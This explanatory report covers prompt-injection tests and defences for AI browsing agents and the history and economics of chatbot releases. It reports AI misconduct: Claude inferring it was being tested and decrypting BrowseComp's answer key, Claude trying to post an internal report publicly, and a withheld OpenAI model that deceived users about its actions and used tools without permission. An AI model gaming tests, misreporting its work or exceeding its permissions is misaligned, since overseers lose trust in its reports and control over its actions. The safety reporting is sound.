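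Trajectory Labs counted an attack as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as leaked data or fraud. Anthropic paid for the study but did not see the scenarios beforehand. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so they were new to every model tested. Real attackers can keep adjusting their text to the model they are attacking, so fixed attacks are a fairly easy test. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections built into the two companies' browser products. For these reasons, the gap between the Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold for the products people use.

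The effect of the reviewing model is easier to interpret, because the comparison is between the same model with and without the reviewer. The reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the reviewer had few left to stop.

Although none of the attacks in the 129 browser scenarios succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks. That rate would be serious for a widely used product, because an attacker can plant the same text on many pages with almost no effort.

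Models' resistance to prompt injection improved quickly during 2026. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A developer can make successful attacks rare without being able to guarantee that every attack will fail.

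### What the defences cost the user

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* described three defences for its early agent: refusing high-risk tasks, asking the user to confirm critical actions, and monitoring for threats. Later products have added more defences, but every defence makes an agent somewhat less convenient, and therefore less worth buying.

Permission prompts use up the user's attention, and they work badly. Claude Code users approved 97% of them in August 2026. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were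 not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but that does not explain why the refusal rate fell over a session. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Atlas had a stricter form of supervision called Watch Mode, which stopped the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user moved to another tab. A user who has to watch the whole task saves little time by delegating it. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a commentary on remarks by OpenAI's security chief, argues that applying such a rule to whole websites is too broad because it would restrict the agent and tire users until they became complacent.

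Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and urged people to learn responsible use. Willison doubted that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. He thought viruses had been better controlled on phones, where the system tightly limits what software can do. The figures from Claude Code support his view, since even professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

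A list of approved sites limits where hostile text can come from and where data can go. This suits an agent with a narrow job, such as filing expenses in one company's system, but not an agent looking for apartments, because the best listing may be on a site that nobody thought to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

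ChatGPT has a looser version of the list. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks the user to approve certain links, especially on sites whose owners have asked OpenAI not to index them. This is probably because an unfamiliar address might contain a secret from the user's conversation, while one already in a public index cannot.

A provider can also give the agent saved copies of web pages. The agent's request then goes to the provider's own store instead of the site, so the site's owner cannot collect data hidden in the web address. This defence mainly prevents data leaks, because a saved page can still contain planted instructions. An agent limited to saved pages cannot check up-to-date prices, open pages that require a login, or fill in forms.

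Atlas's logged-out mode kept private data from the agent, so it could research a holiday but not change an existing booking.

The newest defence replaces the user's approval with a second model. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans, under the name auto mode. The second model checks each action Claude proposes and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands Anthropic had shown to its testers. Separately, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The second model missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

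Auto mode is less of a burden on users than the other defences. Anthropic no longer charges subscribers for the extra computing, and Claude usually finds another approach when the reviewer blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. At Gusto, one of the companies using it, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. The remaining risk is that the reviewer misses some dangerous actions, and no person will see those before they happen.

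The reviewer also catches mistakes that no attacker caused. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the reviewer stopped it. An agent with private data and a way to send it out can therefore leak that data while trying to finish its task, even without an attacker.

Dots combine several of these methods. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot works on its own computer, users can set rules for what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts.

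### When a tested model can look up the answers

Web access also makes models harder to test, because the answers to many benchmarks are online. The best-documented case comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's March 2026 account, reports that 11 answers in a multi-agent version of the test came from material about the benchmark. Most of this material had leaked through ordinary publications such as research papers and blog posts.

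In two stranger runs, Claude suspected that its question came from a test and tried to find out which one. According to The Decoder, it went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp. The benchmark's makers had encrypted the answers, but the key was in public code, so Claude wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool could not open the answer file, it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. One of these runs used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the typical amount, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026).

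Claude had permission to browse, and the code and files were public, so it did this without breaking out of its environment. The encryption could keep the answers out of ordinary search results, but an agent that could read the code and write a program could still decrypt them.

The leaks had little effect on the score. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 records that after the company blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A single agent had found unintended solutions to three questions, and marking those wrong lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended more on the leaks. Anthropic reports that it could answer only five of its 11 affected questions without them.

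For a safety test, the two strange runs matter more than the lost fraction of a point. Testers usually assume that a model treats a test like any other task. A model that can work out which test it is taking might behave differently as a result, and correcting the score would not show whether it had.

Developers protect tests much as they protect users. When Mythos Preview took the academic exam with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions. A second model then read every run's records and flagged answers that seemed to come from such sites, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. However, a list of blocked sites soon goes out of date, as the extra copy on Hugging Face shows.

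Browsing agents can add to the problem by leaving public traces of test questions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness* post explains that some shopping sites automatically turn each search query into a permanent web page, even when they have no matching product. If an agent searches such a site for part of a test question, a later agent may find the resulting page. Testers could avoid this by giving every model the same saved collection of pages, but they would then learn less about how models handle the live web.

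## How chatbots came to be released to the public

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people could sign up and use it for free. Two years earlier, the company vetted everyone who used its language models. It opened access partly in planned steps and partly in a two-week rush.

### From vetted customers to open sign-up

In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, ending with the full weights. But from June 2020 it offered the more capable GPT-3 to approved customers through an API and did not publish the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, most organisations could not run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it.

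Customers had to apply, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered a product especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of any text they liked, as ChatGPT largely does. It listed safer designs, such as filtering the output, limiting its length or keeping a person involved.

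OpenAI relaxed these rules as it gained experience. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November, crediting better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Its image generator, DALL·E 2, opened up in similar steps over about six months. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) lists 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022, then 1,000 new users a week in April. A paid version brought in more than a million people from June, and by September anyone could sign up.

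### What OpenAI released in November 2022

ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that ChatGPT scored about the same as those models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. OpenAI had trained it on conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

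When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described it as a "research preview" that would help the company learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The company warned that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, was often too wordy, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. It also expected its content filter to miss some unsafe text.

OpenAI held back GPT-4, a much stronger model. In early 2023, three current or former employees told The New York Times that GPT-4 had been nearly ready and that OpenAI had planned to release it early that year, along with a few chatbots for trying it out (the article also ran in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*). In mid-November 2022, executives instead told staff to release a chatbot with the older model in two weeks.

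ChatGPT did not look promising at first. The team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, recalled that roughly 10% used it every day. In *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them. It then went back to ChatGPT, which Brockman described as almost a last resort.

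The safety checks were modest. Staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, and trusted users had early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team did not see a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Schulman said that limited tests suggested ChatGPT was somewhat more truthful and safer than existing models. This was a reasonable comparison between models, but it left out the change in users from developers who had passed a review, or at least signed up to build something, to the whole public. Within months people got ChatGPT to write malicious code for stealing credit card numbers. Agarwal said the team already knew such tricks were possible, but that the product's popularity had made them urgent.

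### Who knew, and what they expected

Willison (2023) quotes an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reporting that many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch of ChatGPT. An unnamed employee told them about a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up in five days.

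The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes an internal poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Somebody guessed a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. Another account gives a different highest guess, unless it describes a separate poll, but both suggest that staff expected a small audience. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), Brockman predicted on the eve of the launch that it would produce at most one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes.

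These forecasts help explain the decision, since a trial with 50,000 users would have been much smaller than the one OpenAI had just run with DALL·E 2. But the company set no limit to keep it small. Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours, and after two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to two people who knew the figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers that number more reliable than the often repeated 100 million, which came from a company that estimates web traffic from browser extensions.

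OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the company on behalf of its nonprofit parent, did not know about the release in advance either. Two former directors testified about this in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner said she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a slightly different version, in which she first heard after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Shivon Zilis said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication.

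Toner and Zilis testified by name and under oath, so their accounts are some of the best evidence about the launch, but neither was a neutral witness. Toner belonged to the board that fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026) and works for one of his companies. Musk lost the case, but it concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle what the board knew.

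### Did fear of a rival set the date?

The Times's anonymous sources said some executives feared other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The executives also thought that releasing an old model quickly would bring feedback for improving the new one. An OpenAI spokesman declined to comment.

Named employees described the decision differently. Fedus and Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman both thought it important to give people access to AI quickly. Some colleagues had wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. In a CNBC interview summarised by OODA Loop, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled that executives spent a whole meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT at all, and that Altman favoured "just trying it".

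A third version falls between these. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI revived the chatbot after its specialised alternatives failed to catch on with staff and after tools such as Stable Diffusion, another company's image generator, caused an explosion of activity in AI. This suggests that other companies' releases influenced OpenAI, but Forbes names no source for this explanation in that passage.

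The claim about rivals comes from anonymous employees, while the people who gave their names talked about learning from users. There are reasons not to dismiss the anonymous account. Those employees spoke about two months after the launch, whereas The Verge did its interviews two years later. Staff speaking on the record for a company also have an obvious reason to emphasize learning over beating competitors. The accounts also overlap, since the anonymous employees mentioned feedback too.

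Fear of rivals also explains the timing better than a wish for feedback does. OpenAI already planned to release several chatbots within months, so a wish for feedback doesn't explain the sudden two-week deadline. Worry about being second is the most plausible explanation in these accounts, and it probably influenced the date, though no named participant confirms this in any of them.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

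At least one of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic, also had a chatbot. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company, which then had about 50 employees, finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but decided to keep testing it internally. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

Amodei's main reason for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT was that a release might start a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. He repeated this on a podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him saying Anthropic worried that a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", and Perrigo estimates that it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

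Most of this account comes from Amodei, long after the event, and it helps his company's reputation for caution. But he told Perrigo in 2024, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", and added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two companies with chatbots would both prefer that neither start a race, but each does better by releasing its own, whatever the other does. Releasing wins customers and investors if the other company waits, and avoids losing them if it doesn't. So both release and end up in the race they wanted to avoid. Anthropic could avoid starting a race itself by waiting, but it could not stop OpenAI from starting one. It also continued to build the technology, and some critics told Perrigo that its work on frontier models adds to the competitive pressure anyway.

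### Google and Microsoft respond

Google reportedly declared a "code red", its term for an internal emergency, and sped up work on many AI products. It already had the technology. DeepMind, which Google owns, had recently presented a chatbot called Sparrow that could look things up online, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time. But chatbots threatened Google's search business, because people who could get a direct answer might stop looking through pages of links and advertisements. According to Kahn, search brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, about 60% of Google's total revenue.

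Microsoft had the opposite incentive. Its search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market against more than 90% for Google, so it had little to lose by changing how search worked. It had also been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. Microsoft released Bing chat in February. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing chat ran on a "next-generation" model customised for search, which many people took to be GPT-4.

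Google released its own chatbot, Bard, later renamed Gemini. Google and Microsoft both had more to lose from mistakes than OpenAI did. Agarwal pointed out that a single false answer became a big issue for them because people expect a search engine to be accurate. Bing chat's best-known failure, by contrast, was telling a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse and spend his life with the chatbot, as Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* recalls.

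Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 to the public through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about this test.

### Why ChatGPT got a paid plan

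Every answer from ChatGPT takes up time on expensive chips. When too many people sent requests at once, some got an "at capacity" error page. Altman put the cost of an average conversation at "single-digit cents". The Times reported roughly five million visits a day. If each visit involved one conversation, those conversations would have cost roughly $350,000 to $3 million a week. ChatGPT carried no advertising.

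OpenAI could not easily absorb this. According to documents Kahn obtained, the company expected revenue of just under $30 million in 2022 and expenses of about $545 million, about three-quarters of which was for computing and data. The documents gave the net loss as $544.5 million, but that is the sum of the expenses, and the loss after subtracting revenue would have been about $515 million.

In January 2023 some users saw a paid version of ChatGPT for $42 a month. It offered access at busy times, faster answers and priority for new features, according to Fortune (2023). On February 1 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus, with the same three benefits for $20 a month. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) that subscriptions would help keep the free version available to as many people as possible.

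The plan let OpenAI earn money from a shortage. Without adding chips, it could sell priority by putting subscribers' requests ahead of free users'. Even at nine cents a conversation, the $20 monthly fee covered more than 200 conversations. But to pay for its whole 2022 computing bill, OpenAI would have needed about 1.7 million people to subscribe for a full year.

Priority access is worth less as a company adds capacity and queues get shorter, so OpenAI needed another reason for people to pay. When it announced Plus, it did not say whether subscribers would get GPT-4, as ITPro pointed out in *OpenAI launches $20 ChatGPT Plus in search of greater revenue*. It released GPT-4 the following month, and only subscribers could use it in ChatGPT. In December 2024, OpenAI similarly introduced a $200 plan that included a specialised reasoning model. Stronger models also tend to cost more to run, so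 limiting them to subscribers saved computing power as well as encouraging people to pay.

### Three explanations

OpenAI's need for money to buy computing power explains much of what it did before and after the ChatGPT launch. Altman testified in 2026 that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million in donations when they needed hundreds of millions or even billions, according to The Mendocino Voice. A company with this need would likely seek paying customers and avoid giving away scarce capacity. The 2020 API, which OpenAI described as a way to fund research, and the paid ChatGPT Plus subscription both fit this pattern.

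The need for money does not explain the launch of ChatGPT well. OpenAI released it for free when, as Lightcap recalled, the company had few chips to spare and saw itself mainly as a supplier to developers and businesses. It was also raising money from investors, and Kahn mentions the cynical theory that ChatGPT was meant to impress them. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. The low user forecasts support that account, because a chatbot with 50,000 users would not have impressed many investors. The need for money was also partly a result of the launch. In testimony quoted by Lopatto, Altman said that after ChatGPT came out, "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute".

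OpenAI says gradual public exposure is safer because developers learn about problems while models are still weak. On that reasoning, it would release models in small steps, starting with weaker ones and widening access only after each step had gone well. The API and DALL·E 2 followed that pattern closely. ChatGPT followed part of it, because OpenAI released a familiar model and held back a stronger one. Leike told Heaven that it is very hard to foresee a system's real safety problems before people use it, so the team put a lot of emphasis on monitoring.

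OpenAI went straight from a limited group of testers to releasing ChatGPT to everybody. It could have admitted 1,000 people a week, as it had done with DALL·E 2 seven months earlier. A company following a careful plan would also have told its directors and all its safety staff in advance, and OpenAI did not. The delay to GPT-4 is weak evidence of caution, because OpenAI had already scheduled its release for early 2023, and Microsoft reportedly gave the model to users in India without waiting for the safety review. Belief in gradual exposure probably made the launch seem acceptable to the people who approved it, but it does not explain the two-week deadline.

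If competition was the main motive, companies should have released whatever they had ready and responded quickly to rivals. OpenAI's use of an old model at short notice fits this, and the events of early 2023 fit even better, when Google and Microsoft rushed to release chatbots despite the risk to their reputations. Competition explains OpenAI's quiet launch of ChatGPT less well, because a company trying to capture a market would probably have advertised the product and arranged enough servers.

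Anthropic is the clearest exception. It was small, had a comparable product and stood to gain a great deal from being first, but it waited until March 2023 to release Claude, by which time holding it back could no longer prevent a race. Competition made waiting expensive, but a company could still do it, at least if its founder controlled the decision and was willing to lose the money.

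## What subscription income does to release decisions

When Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, it had about 50 employees and no large user base. By late 2026 it had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Both companies now need revenue from released models to pay their bills, which gives them a reason to release new ones early. How strong that reason is depends on how a company charges, who its customers are and how long its cash would last.

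### Why a model's first months matter most

A developer pays for training once, up front, and makes no sales from the finished model until people outside the company can use it. Each answer then costs a little more in chip time and electricity. If customers pay more than that, the difference goes towards the training bill.

Release timing matters because customers will pay most for a model when they can't get a better one elsewhere. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the company keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to run it. Sales would be $500 million a month until a rival overtakes the model six months from now, and $200 million a month after that. If the company releases the model today, it recovers the training cost in five months. If it first spends two months on extra safety tests, it has only four months in the lead and recovers the cost eight and a half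 months from now, which is three and a half months later.

The example overstates the cost of waiting for an established company, because it keeps selling its previous model in the meantime. It loses only the difference between what the old and new models would earn. That difference is small while the old model still leads and grows large once customers have started to leave, so a company that has fallen behind loses the most money by delaying a release out of caution.

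Some evidence from 2026 suggests that falling behind competitors slows a company's growth. ChatGPT reached a billion users in July, missing OpenAI's internal target of the end of 2025. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, attributes the slowdown to Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's own growth then slowed over the summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this happened because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal, and it is hard to separate the two explanations with only one summer's figures.

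Competition can also lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown.

### What ChatGPT's subscribers might pay

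OpenAI said at a press briefing on December 2, 2026, that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, a count that includes business subscriptions. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures, the company's latest, and credits Business Insider.

The number of paying users grew by roughly 70% in nine months, from about 59 million in February to more than 100 million. The February total combines the more than 50 million individual subscribers OpenAI reported with more than 9 million business users. The business figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news report that credits Bloomberg for the December figures. Leaving out the business users in February would make the total appear to have doubled. Weekly users grew by about a third over the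 same period, from 900 million.

About 8% of weekly users therefore pay. If each of them paid $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI would receive $24 billion a year. The real figure could be well above or below this, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many people are on each plan. Every million subscribers who pay $100 a month instead of $20 would add nearly $1 billion a year. If half the subscribers paid only $10, because of discounts or cheaper plans, the total would fall to $18 billion. The estimate also holds the number of subscribers constant for a year and excludes API revenue.

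### How the way of charging changes the incentive

A subscriber pays the same flat monthly fee however much they use the model, so the provider gains when new people subscribe and loses a little on each request. This rewards frequent launches of impressive features, along with limits on how much anyone can use them. OpenAI, for example, offered Dots to individuals on its Pro plan before extending them to Plus. Like a staged release, this limited who had access at first, but it selected people who could afford the high price, whether or not they were trustworthy.

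Flat fees also give companies a reason to make models generally available. In 2020 OpenAI could review each application to use GPT-3, because it had few customers and each was building a product. It could hardly do the same for 100 million people, most of whom probably pay about $20 a month.

With pay-per-use pricing, which is usual for APIs, the provider earns more when the model does more work, so it benefits most from agents that can keep working for a long time. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, describes Anthropic's ambition to have millions of autonomous collaborators handling weeks-long assignments. One such agent could bring in as much money as many people chatting. Pausing to ask for permission delays that income, so this pricing rewards providers more for making agents autonomous than for reaching a large public.

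API customers can also move their spending quickly, since a program written for one company's model often needs only small changes to use another's. Of all the ways of charging, API fees probably make a company's income depend most on having the best model at any given moment.

A business contract can reduce that effect if the customer commits to spend a minimum amount. It also makes vetting practical, because a developer that sells to a few thousand organisations knows who they are and can offer a new model to some of them without opening it to the public. Businesses may also insist on reliability, because they have to answer for what an agent does on their behalf. Franzen reports that Anthropic has warned it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it.

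Advertising gives a company the strongest reason for a wide release, because it earns money from people who pay nothing. To make another $24 billion a year from ChatGPT's 1.1 billion non-paying users, OpenAI would need about $22 a year in advertising income from each. But advertisers pay to reach people, and an older, cheaper model may hold people's attention just as well. Advertising therefore gives a company more reason to make its chatbot free and engaging than to give everyone its strongest model. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no advertising business.

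### What Anthropic's accounts show

A company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, before selling shares to the American public. It describes the company's finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026 and amended it a week later. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) lists Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

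The table shows figures for the first three quarters of 2026. The second- and third-quarter figures come from the amended filing, and the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
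| Third | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Percentage growth naturally falls as a company gets bigger, but the dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, most of it on paper. The company had borrowed by issuing notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it recorded the notes as a larger debt. Mowshowitz points out that the company's cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

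*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, including more than 1,900 that had spent over $1 million and about 250 that had spent over $10 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). If each had spent only the minimum for its group, they would have paid about $5.2 billion in total, or 15% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. Their real share must be larger, though these counts don't show by how much.

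Most of the growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which on the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. If the same rate applied in the third quarter, those customers would account for roughly 75% of that quarter's revenue.

A company that sells to businesses still faces pressure to release new models quickly. The pressure may even be greater, because large customers can compare models closely and easily cut their spending. But selling to businesses weakens the commercial case for releasing each new model to the whole public. A company in Anthropic's position could offer its strongest model only to its 1,900 largest customers and still keep much of its income.

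### Paying for the computers

As of the amended filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Rijo describes this as spending over the next two decades, which would average about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of what Anthropic would earn annually at its third-quarter rate.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly. Failing to meet certain obligations could also put the company in default on others. Under contracts like these, idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, so holding back a model saves very little money.

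At least $269 billion of the commitments are to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies earn money both by renting computers to Anthropic and by reselling its models, so they have their own reasons to want new models on sale, although Google also has a competing model.

A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. Anthropic underestimated how much computing it would need, and in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion, about 29% of revenue, on short-term capacity. That capacity cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. When extra computing is that expensive, new customers are less profitable, and a company has a commercial reason to add them slowly. That reason will weaken as Anthropic's cheaper long-term capacity comes into service.

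Nolan puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September, enough to cover more than two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate with no sales. Two years is a generous estimate, because lenders might withdraw credit from a company with no income, and the new data centres would add to its expenses. Even so, Anthropic could survive delaying one model by several months, but it could not meet its long-term commitments without many years of large sales.

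CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. The new shareholders have little formal power over release decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance their financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

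Anthropic's shareholders cannot easily replace its directors for delaying a model. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the value of any shares its employees own. But the computing contracts probably put more pressure on Anthropic, because it owes those payments however its directors or shareholders vote.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

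Companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from investors who later lose money, so the list is long and pessimistic. Including a risk shows that the company foresaw the possibility of a problem, but it doesn't mean the company expects the problem to happen.

Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It also warned that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills sees a conflict here because investors will want Anthropic to build better models than its competitors. If abilities did outpace safety measures, Anthropic would have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it before the measures were ready, and the warning does not establish which it would do.

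*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with hidden faults could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. Anthropic also expects that it may become worse at measuring how well its models follow their intended aims, because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. A company in that position would need more time for testing while competition was reducing the time available.

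In its amended filing, Anthropic added a warning that it may "imminently" reach what its Responsible Scaling Policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The policy ties the safeguards Anthropic must have to the abilities of its models, and reaching this level would bring additional safety rules into force. Yet Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as describing a business plan that depends on the same progress, with AI helping to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

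A company can profit from a model without releasing it, by using it to speed up its own research and earning money later from the model's successors. Commercial pressure could therefore shift from public release towards internal deployment, where customers and outside researchers would see less of the model.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will take the other steps in Pacing the Frontier, a plan for slowing down, only if the whole industry does. Dario Amodei described the same prisoner's dilemma when he looked back on 2022, but in that case Anthropic chose to wait alone. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. The S-1 may therefore make Anthropic sound less cautious than it is.

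Income can be a reason for caution too, because a harmful model can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. But this incentive is weakest for the worst accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. An accident that would bankrupt it ten times over is financially no worse for it than one that would bankrupt it once. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

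### Sales that companies gave up

The best evidence that income alone does not decide releases is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, its product for programmers. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on September 28 that OpenAI had abandoned the launch. The company confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

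The model would have appealed to customers because it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

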